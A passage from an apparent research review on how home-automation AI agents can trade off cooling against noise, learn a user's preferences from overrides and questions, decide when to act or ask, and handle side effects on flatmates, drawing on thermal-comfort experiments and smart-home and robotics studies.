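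### Experiments that trade heat against noise

The average rates in two office experiments, one by Clausen and colleagues and one by Gunnarsen and Santos, differed by almost a factor of two. Other experiments widen the range.

Pellerin and Candas (2004) put 18 lightly dressed people, one at a time, in a climate chamber for two-hour sessions with recorded fan noise. One group sat at 18 °C, one at 24 °C and one at 30 °C, and each person heard the noise at 35, 60 and 75 decibels in separate sessions. One degree was equivalent to 2.6 decibels after 30 minutes and 2.9 at steady state. More noise made the temperature less pleasant in all three groups.

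At the other extreme is a Japanese study by Horie and colleagues (1985), which Clausen and colleagues summarise. It collected comfort ratings in one room over three years. An increase from 28 to 31 °C reduced comfort as much as an increase in noise from 40 to 70 decibels, or 10 decibels per degree.

These averages lead to three different choices in Lena's bedroom:

| Experiment | Sound | Decibels equivalent to 1 °C | w | Best option |
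|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horie and colleagues | Noise of varying level | 10 | 0.10 | Air conditioner |
| Gunnarsen and Santos | Air conditioner | 7 | 0.14 | Air conditioner |
| Clausen and colleagues | Road traffic | 3.9 | 0.26 | Fan |
| Pellerin and Candas, steady state | Fan | 2.9 | 0.34 | Neither |
| Pellerin and Candas, 30 minutes | Fan | 2.6 | 0.38 | Neither |

The methods explain some of the spread. Each participant in the 2004 experiment sat at only one temperature, so the rate depends on comparing groups of about six people. Clausen and colleagues' participants judged each room after a minute, while those in the Philippine experiment had hours to adjust and had lived in a hot climate all their lives. *The Influence on Temperature of Noise, Air Velocity and Window Area*, which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that participants could adjust the temperature every five minutes.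 They preferred warmer rooms when cooling brought more noise, so they were trading some coolness for quiet, not just aiming for a fixed temperature.

Starting conditions also affect how much noise and temperature matter to people's comfort. *Combined Effects of PMV and Acoustics on Indoor Environmental Perception* (Yang, 2016) describes an experiment by Pellerin and Candas (2003) with 108 participants and 44 combinations of temperature (14 to 34 °C) and fan noise (35 to 85 decibels). Noise had a large effect on comfort in sessions that began at a comfortable 24 °C with 85-decibel noise, while temperature was the main factor in sessions that began quiet but too hot or too cold. An agent that asks Lena about noise while she is standing in a hot bedroom may therefore get a different answer than if it asked after she had spent an hour beside a loud machine.

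An agent might also adjust the rate for room temperature, but the evidence conflicts even on which direction to adjust it. In the 2004 experiment, people were less sensitive to noise when the room was far from a neutral temperature. Yang, however, found noise was least annoying at a neutral 25 °C, and suggests that listening time explains the difference, since those participants heard each sound for two minutes instead of 30 minutes or more.

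The wider literature is also unclear on how heat and noise interact. *Review of multi-domain approaches to indoor environmental perception and behaviour* (Schweiker, Ampatzi and colleagues, 2020) covers 219 papers on how conditions such as heat, light and noise combine. One experiment it discusses found that noise slightly affects thermal comfort but temperature doesn't affect the perception of noise. Another found that temperature slightly affects comfort with noise but noise doesn't affect how warm people feel. Nearly half of the laboratory studies had fewer than 30 participants. These conflicting results and small samples are a reason for a home agent to use a simple rate with a wide margin of error instead of an elaborate formula for the interaction.

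### When people would rather leave a machine off

A trade-off rate also predicts when a device is too loud to be worth using. Gunnarsen and Santos measured the noise of 13 window air conditioners in offices in Quezon City and found an average of 62.5 decibels, with a standard deviation of 5.2. They judged several too noisy for the relief they gave.

Suppose an office is at 45 decibels with its air conditioner off and 62.5 with it on. If a person accepts 7 decibels of added noise per degree of cooling, the machine has to cool the room by at least 2.5 °C to make up for its noise. At 3.9 decibels per degree, it needs to cool the room by 4.5 °C, and at 2.9, by 6 °C. A person who accepts only 2.9 decibels per degree might sensibly leave the machine off on most days, while someone who accepts 7 would use it all summer.

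In a 1994 paper by Kim, 16 Danish participants chose between two chambers, and traffic noise of about 60 decibels corresponded to 60% dissatisfaction. Yang infers that 60% of occupants might turn off an air conditioner that loud. That inference goes too far, because a person can dislike the noise and still prefer it to the heat. In Clausen and colleagues' chambers, 60 decibels at a neutral temperature was about as unpleasant as 28.4 °C in a quiet room. If switching off the air conditioner would leave the room at 28.4 °C, their results suggest that people would be evenly divided.

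Both predictions come from chambers where a researcher controlled the conditions. At home, a person who leaves a range hood off while frying may dislike the noise, may have forgotten the hood, or may think the food doesn't need it. An agent has to know the reason before it can use this behaviour as evidence about noise.

### Whether an average fits one person

Clausen and colleagues provide a way to estimate how much people differ. They fitted a curve to the share of ratings that expressed dissatisfaction with traffic noise. It is equivalent to

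share dissatisfied = Φ((L − 58.6) / 9.2),

where L is the noise level in decibels and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The curve gives 17% dissatisfied at 50 decibels, 56% at 60 and 89% at 70. The standard deviation of 9.2 decibels is worth 2.4 °C at their average exchange rate, which is more than the difference between the fan and the air conditioner in Lena's bedroom. Some of this spread comes from the same person answering differently on different occasions, so it overstates the differences between people. It also measures tolerance for noise alone, and the people who tolerate noise well may be the ones who tolerate heat well.

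People's ideal temperatures vary as well. Gunnarsen and Santos found a standard deviation of 1.8 °C in the temperature participants considered neutral, and cite other studies that found 1.2 and 2.6 °C. One person's ideal can also change during an evening. In the noise sessions, the preferred temperature changed by 0.36 °C an hour, which the researchers attribute to people relaxing.

Sleep is the largest gap in this evidence, since the participants were awake. Someone reading a book can decide that a hum is worth the cool air, but a sleeper can't, and the noise may wake them without their remembering it in the morning. A rate measured in an office is therefore a reasonable starting point for Lena's evening, but a poor one for her night. A limit based on the WHO's guideline of 30 decibels has better support at night, though even the fan would exceed it.

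If people get used to the noise, an agent could allow more of it over time. The available results suggest little adjustment within a session. Clausen and colleagues cite an experiment by Poulsen in which annoyance at the same traffic recording did not depend on how long people listened, up to 30 minutes. The rate in Pellerin and Candas also changed only slightly between 30 minutes and steady state. These experiments don't cover weeks of sleeping beside the same machine, so the agent should recheck a stored rate after a month or two.

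The kind of sound matters at least as much as the time. Yang played six sounds to 24 students, each at the same four levels from 45 to 60 decibels. On average, the students found the café, the traffic and especially the fan annoying, but not the birdsong, the music or the running water. If the agent learns a rate from Lena's fan, it could therefore be too reluctant to open a window onto a garden.

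Yang's results also cast doubt on penalizing every decibel equally. Averaged over the six sounds, annoyance did not differ significantly between 45, 50 and 55 decibels and rose significantly only at 60. For traffic noise alone, however, Clausen and colleagues found that annoyance rose almost perfectly linearly between 40 and 75 decibels. A linear penalty may therefore be adequate for one kind of sound but misleading for a mixture.

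So the agent can use an average rate as a first guess, and treat it as a range to limit the harm if the guess is wrong. Gunnarsen and Santos give 0.1 to 0.4 degrees per decibel for temperatures near the comfortable level, a range that includes the averages in the table above. Within that range, the fan is at most the equivalent of 1.1 °C worse than Lena's best option. The air conditioner could be up to 2 °C worse, and doing nothing up to 2.5 °C worse. An agent that knows nothing about Lena except her ideal should start with the fan.

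### Ways to learn a personal rate

Direct questions work better for learning limits and rankings, which people can state in their own words, than for learning the rate at which someone would trade one preference for another. The agent could ask, "How many degrees of cooling would you give up to make the room ten decibels quieter?" and get the rate from one answer. But most people have never compared the two, so even a confident answer may be little better than a guess.

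A paired choice is easier. The agent offers two options that Lena can experience, such as the air conditioner one night and the fan the next, and asks which she would rather have. If option a is cooler and louder than option b, she should be indifferent between them at the rate

w* = (t(b) − t(a)) / (n(a) − n(b)),

where t and n are the excess degrees and decibels. For the air conditioner and the fan, w* = (2 − 0) / (15 − 6) = 0.22. If she prefers the fan, her rate is above 0.22, and if she prefers the air conditioner, it is below.

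If Lena prefers the air conditioner to the fan, the agent knows her best option, provided the model is right. If she prefers the fan, her rate is between 0.22 and 0.4, and the most the agent could lose by running the fan falls from 1.1 °C to 0.4 °C. Asking her to choose between the fan and no cooling would then settle which option is best. The agent still wouldn't know whether her rate is 0.25 or 0.30, but it would need more precision only if a new device, such as the desk fan, created a closer choice.

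Real answers are less reliable than this. If Lena gives an answer that misrepresents her usual preference one time in five, the majority of three independent answers will be wrong about 10% of the time. The agent can avoid some errors through the way it runs the test:

- It should alternate which option comes first, since the starting conditions affect what people notice. Clausen and colleagues had groups enter their two chambers in opposite orders.
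- It should wait at least half an hour after cooling the room. Clausen and colleagues cite evidence that people feel colder just after a drop in temperature than they do once they have settled, so an early answer would flatter the air conditioner.
- For sleep, it should ask in the morning about the whole night, preferably after several nights with each option.

The agent can learn from overrides without asking questions. If Lena switches from the air conditioner to the fan at a quarter past midnight, she has made a real choice in the right context, and if noise was the reason, her rate is above 0.22. But the agent can misread an override, for example when she only wanted to escape a draught. A lack of overrides is also weak evidence, because someone half asleep may put up with a noise instead of reaching for a phone. The agent also can't learn from overrides about options it never tries.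 If it always runs the air conditioner and Lena always turns it off, it can't tell whether she would have liked the fan.

These methods work well together. The agent can start with the published range, use overrides to spot where its guess may be wrong, and ask a few questions about paired choices where the answer would change what it does. *User Preferences in Intelligent Environments* warns that asking too much of users can cancel out the benefits of the system, so the agent shouldn't ask a question if it would run the fan whatever the answer.

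### The danger of too much detail

Storing more detail about preferences can make an agent worse. Yu and colleagues discuss this problem for the commands in IoTGPT's task memory. If the agent stored each subtask separately for every context, the memory would grow quickly and knowledge would be harder to reuse in similar situations, but if it ignored context, it would lose the user's preferences. They therefore gave the task memory a separate level for contexts.

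An agent also has less data about each preference when it distinguishes more contexts. Suppose it has 100 log entries and each reveals something about one property. With six properties and one context, it has on average about 17 entries for each level it must infer. With ten contexts, it has fewer than two. If it also separates the hours before and after midnight, it has fewer than one, so it would have to infer many levels from a single entry or none.

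Scoring the effect of each action makes the table even larger. *User Preferences in Intelligent Environments* describes a function that assigns a number to every combination of preference, service and context. In one example, light adds three units to safety, takes one from finances and has no effect on fun. A home with six preferences, 30 actions and ten contexts would need 1,800 numbers. Engineers could supply some and the agent could learn others, but no user would check them all.

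A better structure for Lena is one general rate with exceptions. The agent can estimate the rate for a context by mixing the evidence from that context with the general rate:

w_c = (m · e + k · g) / (m + k).

Here m is the number of observations in the context, e is the rate they suggest, g is the general rate, and k sets how much evidence the agent needs before it departs from g. Suppose Lena's general rate is 0.15, her choices after midnight suggest 0.35, and k is 4. After two such nights the estimate is 0.217, just too low for the agent to stop running the air conditioner. After the third it is 0.236, and the agent switches to the fan.

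With k = 1, the agent would have switched after the first night, sparing Lena two noisy nights. It would also have switched if she had turned off the air conditioner that night because of a headache.

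## When to act on a default and when to ask

If the agent had asked Lena why she turned off the air conditioner, it would have learned about her headache, but it would also have bothered her while she had it. Answering a question always takes the user some effort, so a designer has to decide which cases justify a question and what the agent should do in the others.

### The case for defaults

Acting on a default is fast and saves the user work. In IoTGPT's usability study, participants using the ordinary SmartThings app took 187.7% longer to set up a hard automation than an easy one, because they had to specify every device action themselves. With IoTGPT, which filled in the details, the increase was 28.1% even when its memory was empty. Yu and colleagues reject continually asking the user for missing values because it would require too much interaction.

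A simple default is also often easier to predict than a learning system. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought the first version of the Nest, a thermostat that builds a schedule from the temperature changes people make. Nine participants said it remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours or steady temperatures. Eight found that the learning worked poorly, including one who couldn't tell how the Nest made its decisions and concluded that setting the schedule by hand was easier. A fixed default such as "cool in quiet mode" does less, but a user can learn it in a day and plan around it.

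Finally, the user can usually reverse a wrong setting. Turning off an air conditioner takes one press of a button, while a question takes up the user's time even when the agent would have guessed right. This argument holds only if the user is awake and notices the mistake.

### Where "always cool" fails

IoTGPT behaves as if its default were to cool the room whenever someone asks for cooling. This favours whichever property the user mentions, although a request shows only what is bothering them now, not what they would give up to fix it. Yu and colleagues' tasks include both "Help me cool off" and "It's a bit too noisy in here". An agent that knew the air conditioner was noisy but always served the property in the request would turn it on after the first request and off after the second, even though the user's preferences hadn't changed.

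The default also fails the same people every time. In the bedroom with four options, the air conditioner on high is the best choice for a user with a trade-off rate of 0.1 degrees per decibel. For a user with a rate of 0.6, it is worse than the best choice by the equivalent of 6 °C. If households are evenly split between these rates, the average loss is 3 °C, but half lose nothing and the other half lose 6 °C on every hot night. Better general knowledge doesn't solve this. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a study of household robots, gives the example of putting away eggs. A robot can use common sense to choose a reasonable place for them, but not to tell whether this user prefers the fridge or the pantry.

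Users may not realise that the agent made a choice. If it reports only "air conditioner on, 20 °C", they don't learn that quiet mode was available. Yang and Newman observe that people often notice a thermostat's automatic changes only afterwards, if at all. One participant's Nest stopped learning after he deleted its unwanted entries, and he assumed it was probably his own fault. Similarly, someone who sleeps badly beside an air conditioner may blame the heat or the machine and never think to correct the agent.

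### Misread overrides

A bad default can also lead the agent to learn the wrong preferences. Because IoTGPT's ontology doesn't link the air conditioner to noise, the agent could mistake a user's dislike of noise for a preference for warmth. Yu and colleagues don't report this happening, but their design suggests the mistake could reinforce itself.

Suppose the agent runs Lena's air conditioner at 20 °C, and she switches it off at midnight because of the noise. The agent then changes the temperature entry in her table for sleeping from "low" to "medium". The next night, it sets the air conditioner to 24 °C. The machine is still loud, so she switches it off again, which adds more false evidence that she likes warmth.

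The error can then spread to other devices, because IoTGPT applies a preference about a property to every device that affects that property. The agent might leave off a quiet fan that Lena would have liked, or overheat her bedroom in winter.

An agent that considers noise as a possible cause would interpret the same override differently. Suppose it assigns equal probability to Lena being sensitive to cold and to her being sensitive to noise. It estimates that, in a bedroom still at 26 °C, someone sensitive to cold would switch off the air conditioner on 5% of nights and someone sensitive to noise on 30%. After one override, the probability that she is sensitive to noise is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%. An agent that doesn't consider noise would attribute the override to cold, however hot the room was.

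The Nest made a related mistake in a real home. One participant turned the temperature down for his visiting pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, and the Nest treated the change as a daily preference. He had been satisfied with the thermostat in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of uninstalling it.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses a robot arm carrying a cup to study the problem. The robot's model includes the cup's distance from the table but not its distance from the person. If the person pushes the arm away from her body, the push also changes the cup's height slightly, and an ordinary learning method infers from this change that she wants the cup closer to the table.

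Their method checks whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change the robot observed. It estimates

β = k / (2 · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. If a much smaller push would have been enough, β is low, so the person probably wanted something else and the robot learns little from the correction. Twelve people tried both methods on four tasks. When they corrected a feature missing from the robot's model, the cautious method produced behaviour significantly closer to what they wanted. When the robot knew the feature, the methods didn't differ significantly.

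This test doesn't transfer directly to an air conditioner, because pressing the off button takes the same effort whatever the reason. In a later paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that a robot can overlook a gap in its model when a feature it knows explains the correction fairly well. More varied corrections can eventually expose the gap. For example, if Lena turns off the air conditioner and immediately turns on the fan, wanting to be warmer explains the first action but not the second.

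A question can settle the matter sooner. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that behaviour alone can't show whether a person doesn't care about a feature or wasn't paying attention to it. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot names the features it is unsure about and asks the person to focus on them when comparing two options. It then treats the answer as evidence about those features only. A home agent could ask Lena in the morning, "You turned off the air conditioner last night. Was it the noise, the temperature or something else?" The last choice lets her report headaches or any side effect missing from the agent's model.

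Yang and Newman propose "exception flagging", in which the system learns from every change except those the user marks as exceptions. This would have handled the daughter's visit. It wouldn't help with the noise, because Lena's dislike of it is a lasting preference that the agent should learn, just not as a preference for warmth. Users may also struggle to tell at the time whether a change is an exception.

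### The act-or-ask calculation

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposes that an agent choose between acting, asking and doing nothing by picking the option with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average of how good each possible outcome would be, weighted by its probability. Horvitz applied this rule to LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages.

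If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utility of acting is

p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted).

The formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same form. When the only alternatives are acting and doing nothing, the agent should act if p is above

harm / (harm + benefit),

where the harm is how much worse acting is than doing nothing if the user doesn't want the action, and the benefit is how much better it is if they do.

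The bedroom example uses costs instead of utilities, so the agent looks for the lowest expected cost. Suppose the user's trade-off rate w is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6, and let q be the cost of interrupting the user, also in degrees:

| Response | Cost at w = 0.1 | Cost at w = 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: air conditioner on high | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| B: quiet mode | 2.8 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
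| C: fan | 4.5 | 7.0 | 5.75 |
| D: nothing | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Ask, then choose the best option | 2.0 + q | 6.0 + q | 4.0 + q |

For an agent that would otherwise always choose A, asking is worthwhile if the user would mind the interruption less than they would mind a 3 °C difference in temperature. For one that would otherwise choose B, the limit is only 0.8 °C. A good compromise therefore makes many questions unnecessary. If the air conditioner had no quiet mode, the best default would be the fan, and the limit would be 1.75 °C.

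The agent may have some evidence about the user's rate. Let p now be the probability that w is 0.1, and suppose first that the agent can only run the air conditioner on high, do nothing or ask. If q is 0.5, it should do nothing when p is below 0.125, ask when p is between 0.125 and about 0.92, and run the air conditioner on high when p is higher. These two values of p are the thresholds in Horvitz's rule.

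When quiet mode is available, asking may never be the best choice. Quiet mode has an expected loss of 6.8 − 4p and asking has an expected loss of 6 − 4p + q, so the difference between them doesn't depend on p. If q, the loss from an interruption, is above 0.8, the agent should never ask. With q at 1, for example, it should do nothing when p is below 0.2, run the air conditioner on high when p is above about 0.87, and use quiet mode in between. This fits Horvitz's advice that an uncertain system should prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week instead of guessing.

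A question is less useful if the answer may be wrong. Suppose one answer in five misrepresents the user's preference. If the user answers that quiet matters more, there is an 80% chance that w is 0.6. Quiet mode then has an expected loss of 6.0, the same as doing nothing. After the opposite answer, the expected loss is 3.6 for quiet mode and 4.0 for the air conditioner on high. Quiet mode is at least as good as any other option after either answer, so asking does not improve the expected outcome.

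However, an answer can be useful for more than one night. If it is reliable and stays valid for 30 similar nights, it is worth up to 30 × 0.8 = 24 °C compared with always using quiet mode. An agent could therefore be justified in asking once but not every evening.

How disruptive a question is also depends on when the agent asks it. Horvitz found that people wanted more time to read a long email before LookOut offered to help, so the program adjusted its delay to the length of the message. A question about noise might be a minor nuisance at nine in the evening but bother the user far more than a 0.8 °C difference in temperature if it wakes them at two in the morning.

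### Studies of clarifying questions

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured the trade-off between successful tasks and demands on the user's attention. They tested eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks, with simulated customers who revealed details only when asked. Each question cost between one and three units of attention, with more for questions that were hard to read or not worth asking. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limiting them had these effects:

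| Maximum questions | Reduction in attention cost | Loss of task reward, out of 100 | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

The limited agents kept 86% to 94% of the total reward, but this makes the limits look better than they were, because the agents could earn much of that reward without asking anything. The last column better shows what the user loses when an agent asks less.

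Asking more questions didn't necessarily improve results more. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When human annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, they judged the one with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time, excluding ties. The main reason was unnecessary questions, such as asking a customer to confirm their only order. A home agent would make the same mistake by asking which air conditioner to use in a room with only one. Questions as broad as "What do you want to do?" also fail on *SMH-Bench*.

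Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16%. *LHAW* (2026) found a clearer effect when the prompt described the user. The prompt described the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5 either as available for questions or as very busy, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The benefit per question was higher when the user was described as very busy. A designer could similarly tell a home agent that the user is in bed, but a limit on questions enforced by software is safer.

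Users can't always answer questions about their preferences. In a shopping test from *Beyond expert users* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked 20 questions about a dress, eight of them before it had looked at the catalogue. It repeated some questions, and the simulated shopper couldn't answer them all. The shopper learned more about what they wanted when the agent described actual items in detail. Someone who has never slept beside an air conditioner in quiet mode may likewise find a trial night more useful than a question.

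### What happens when a robot acts without asking

In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) tested household robots that move objects without being asked, for example by putting out a cereal bowl before breakfast. A language model played the user, who could accept an action, undo it or move the object to a better place. The tests covered three simulated households over several weeks.

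| Method | Change in the number of actions the user had to take |
|---|---|
| Plain language model | 174.5% more |
| STREAK | 159.9% more |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% fewer |
| GAP, the researchers' method | 17.7% fewer |

GAP estimates how often the user accepts each kind of action, and it doesn't immediately repeat one the user rejects. It also plans around the user's goals, so the first two features don't account for its whole advantage.

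The test shows how quickly corrections can add up. STREAK had an F1 score of 0.677 on recordings of people's behaviour, where nobody reacted to the robot. With the simulated user, its score fell to 0.002 because each mistake changed the home and led to more mistakes. Training only on the user's own actions and the robot actions the user had accepted reduced the net share of actions saved by 14.3 percentage points with a scripted user. An agent should therefore keep a record of rejected actions, even when it doesn't know why the user rejected them.

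These results suggest that being able to undo a default does little to justify it if the agent doesn't learn from the user's corrections. However, the simulation treated every action as equal effort, whereas pressing a button on an air conditioner is less work than searching for a misplaced bowl.

### One review at the end

IoTGPT's single review at the end takes little time and lets the user correct several devices together. The review works poorly when the explanation leaves out information the user needs. An explanation such as "Air conditioner on high, about 50 decibels at the bed; quiet mode would be 12 decibels quieter and 2 °C warmer" lets the user weigh noise against temperature, but IoTGPT can't produce it from its own records.

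A review may also come long before the effect. Someone who approves a cooling rule in the afternoon is unlikely to imagine how the cooling will sound at two in the morning. People also become less attentive over time. Most of Yang and Newman's participants paid less attention to the Nest's schedule and energy history once they had settled on a schedule. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that making users check for unsafe commands adds to the burden on users.

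### Approval before every change

Some systems wait for permission each time. SHACR, by Marghalani and colleagues, requires approval before it changes an automation rule. The robot in *ProVox* (2025) suggests a next step, such as packing another item in a lunchbox. It then displays and speaks its plan and waits for the user to confirm it. In a user study, these suggestions reduced the robot's idle time.

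Asking before every change works well when the user is present and paying attention, as in a shared task, or when changes are rare and hard to reverse. In a home with 20 device changes a day, it would produce 600 requests a month, and users would probably start approving them without reading them. Asking permission once for a type of effect, such as noise up to 40 decibels, would require far fewer requests.

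When the user is asleep, the agent must either wake them or wait, and on a very hot night waiting may be the wrong choice.

### Asking once and remembering

An agent that remembers a user's answer can use it on many nights without asking again. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang and colleagues had agents check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier replies. With the same limit on questions, this reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 12.7% with little loss of reward. Agents that reviewed their questions without this record did slightly worse than agents that didn't review them at all, when both demanded the same amount of attention.

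The agent's memory has to distinguish what the user said from what the agent suggested. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a case in which an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors. The user never accepted the suggestion, but the memory system stored it as a preference. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four agents tested followed this supposed preference without checking. A home agent could make the same error if it suggested the air conditioner every night, got no reply, and recorded that the user agreed.

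An agent may also remember an answer and still not follow it. *TellOnce* (2026) examined 32 long transcripts of people working with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a user's correction. This is another reason to have ordinary software enforce a noise limit.

Even a correct answer can become outdated or apply only in one context. An answer Lena gives while reading would mislead the agent after midnight. The agent should store the user's own words with the date and context, and ask again if several later choices contradict them.

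### Acting with a notice and an undo button

The agent can also act immediately, show what it did and offer a quick way to reverse it. For example, it could display the notice "Cooling in quiet mode. High would be 2 °C cooler but louder." Horvitz recommends making automated services easy to stop and reject. For ordinary comfort settings, this approach combines the speed of a default with some of the control of a question.

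A plain undo button would still produce ambiguous data. Buttons marked "too loud" and "too cold" would take no more effort to press and would record the user's reason. The agent could then also make a better correction, such as switching from high to quiet mode instead of turning off the cooling.

This design fails if the user doesn't see the notice or the effect can't be undone. A sleeping person can't respond to a notice, and turning off the air conditioner in the morning doesn't restore the sleep they lost. A phone alert might wake them even if the air conditioner hadn't.

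For a bedroom, the agent can combine these designs. It can ask about noise once, before bed, and store the answer as a limit for sleeping. During the night, it can act within that limit without sending alerts, then ask about any override in the morning. If the user didn't respond, LookOut withdrew its question after a delay that depended on how likely the user was to want help. If the bedroom agent gets no reply, it should use the best default, here quiet mode, and shouldn't record the silence as a preference.

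## When the side effect falls on another person in the home

An agent can ask its user how much noise she would accept for a cooler bedroom, but her answer doesn't cover a flatmate who hears the machine through the wall. Suppose Mia and Omar share a flat, and Mia's air conditioner hangs on the wall between their bedrooms. The heat in Mia's room bothers her, but the noise doesn't because she sleeps with earplugs. Omar's room is already cool, and the noise bothers him.

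In the case that Yu and colleagues describe, one person likes both coolness and quiet, so that person's trade-off rate can settle the matter. Mia and Omar have no shared rate. The agent could ask Mia how many degrees she would give up to spare Omar a decibel, but that would measure her consideration for him, not how badly he sleeps. It could also minimise a sum,

cost = t + k · n,

where t is how many degrees Mia's room is above her ideal and n is how many decibels Omar's room is above his. However, k doesn't describe anyone's preference. It contains a judgement about how much Omar's discomfort should count against Mia's, and somebody has to make that judgement. *Be Considerate* (2021) argues that an agent should take account of the wellbeing and agency of others, and shows how a designer can treat some individuals or groups differently from others. This gives k a place in the agent's objective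 but doesn't settle its value.

Omar may never have spoken to the agent. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) call such a person a non-user, meaning someone who doesn't operate the assistant but is affected by its information, sensors, outputs or actions. They reviewed 58 studies and found 118 cases in which an assistant built around one user created a risk by involving other people. Of the roles they counted for those people, 18.7% were indirect, and only six cases came from households and families. The review doesn't separate people affected by an assistant's actions from people its sensors picked up, so we can't tell from it how often researchers have studied someone in Omar's position.

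Good personalisation doesn't help Omar. *PEC-Home* (2026) describes home agents that serve several users by selecting the relevant user's history for each command. If Mia asks for cooling, such an agent would presumably select her history and miss Omar's dislike of noise, even if he had told the agent about it.

### How this differs from a dispute over one device

Most research on shared homes studies people who want different settings on the same device. If Mia wants the living room at 20 °C and Omar wants it at 26 °C, the agent has two requests about one property, and 23 °C is the midpoint. With the bedroom air conditioner, the agent has only one request, because Omar has no preferred temperature for Mia's room, and there is no midpoint between "cool" and "quiet". Conflict detectors that compare pairs of rules would miss this problem, as they do when one person has both preferences.

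*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) defines conflict in a way that does cover this case. Each user can prefer, dislike or be neutral about an option, and a conflict exists when one user prefers an option that another dislikes. "Air conditioner on high" would count as a conflict, whatever Omar's reason for disliking it. The method then weighs the arguments that users give for their preferences, so Omar still has to state his.

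### Shin and Woo's ontology and decision tree

In *Service Conflict Management Framework for Multi-user Inhabited Smart Home*, Shin and Woo (2009) describe what each application, such as a television or a light controller, does for each user. An ontology lists the settings an application changes, the equipment it needs and its effects on the room. Their sample entry for watching television includes the effect "noise: high", so the format can express a side effect.

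The framework detects a conflict over the room when two running applications push the same condition to different levels. Omar is lying in bed and isn't running any applications, so the air conditioner would be the only one with an effect on noise, and the framework would report no conflict. It would detect the conflict if Omar started a "quiet" application at bedtime with the effect "noise: low". Shin and Woo also assume that one user's applications never conflict with each other, which excludes a single person who wants both coolness and quiet.

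After detecting a conflict, the framework uses a decision tree to choose how to resolve it:

| Situation | Resolution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One user has the highest priority | That user's choice wins | Any application |
| One application, numerical setting | The system computes a compromise, such as the average | Light level |
| One application, other settings, similar preferences | The system picks an item that suits everyone | Television programme |
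| One application, other settings, different preferences | Users choose from a list | Television programme |
| Two applications that interfere slightly | The system adjusts both | Air conditioner and window |
| Two applications that cannot run together | Users choose from a list | Television and DVD player sharing a screen |

When users have to choose, the system sends suggestions to a remote control and the residents discuss them, which Shin and Woo call mediation. If Omar were running a "quiet" application, the tree could lead to a lower fan speed when the interference was small. When the interference was large, the agent would have to start a discussion between two people who are trying to sleep.

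Shin and Woo tested the framework with 12 people from a university, aged 24 to 40, in a laboratory furnished as a home. Two actors played the other residents. The television, DVD player, music player and lights were real, but the air conditioner and window were on-screen animations. Participants tried automatic and mediated solutions and said which they would prefer with their families.

When a conflict involved a single application, participants liked automatic solutions if everyone's preferences were similar, because these avoided arguments. When tastes differed, they preferred to discuss television and music, but after trying both methods they were happy to let the system set the lights. For conflicts between applications, they favoured automatic solutions before trying both methods and mediation afterwards. Almost all of them objected to running the air conditioner with the window open,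 partly because it wastes energy.

This is modest evidence that an agent should let residents talk before it imposes a compromise between two devices. However, the participants were awake, in the same room and of equal priority, and the air-conditioner conflict was about temperature, not noise.

### Users' goals and an administrator's policies

*A Declarative Goal-oriented Framework for Smart Environments with LPaaS* (Bisicchia, Forti and Brogi, 2021) separates users' goals from the mediation policies that reconcile them. In its Prolog-based system, Solomon, users set goals for a part of the home and an administrator writes the policies. Solomon collects the valid goals, applies the policies to find a target for each environmental property, and works out a setting for each device.

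One of their examples is a room that two students share. Alice likes it cool and Bob likes it warm:

```
set(alice, livingroom, roomTemp, 20).
set(bob, livingroom, roomTemp, 26).
```

The administrator's policy averages all goals for the same property, so Solomon sets the air conditioner to (20 + 26) / 2 = 23 °C. A different rule would change the result without requiring Alice or Bob to restate their goals.

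The lights in the same example show how mediation can miss a side effect. Alice wants film lighting at 20 on a scale that goes up to 255, and Bob wants study lighting at 80. Solomon treats these as separate targets, so its averaging policy doesn't average them. It splits Alice's 20 between the corner and small lamps, and Bob's 80 between the main and corner lamps. The corner lamp receives two settings, 10 and 40, and Solomon uses the higher. The main and corner lamps end up at 40 and the small lamp at 10. If we add the lamps together, as the policy does, Alice watches her film at 90 instead of 20. Bisicchia and colleagues don't comment on this.

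Something similar happens in the office example, where two rooms share an air conditioner. One occupant asks for 18 °C and the other for 28 °C. A winter energy policy lowers the higher request to 22 °C, and Solomon then sets the air conditioner to the higher of the two targets. The person who wanted 18 °C gets an air conditioner set to 22 °C and a heater at full power.

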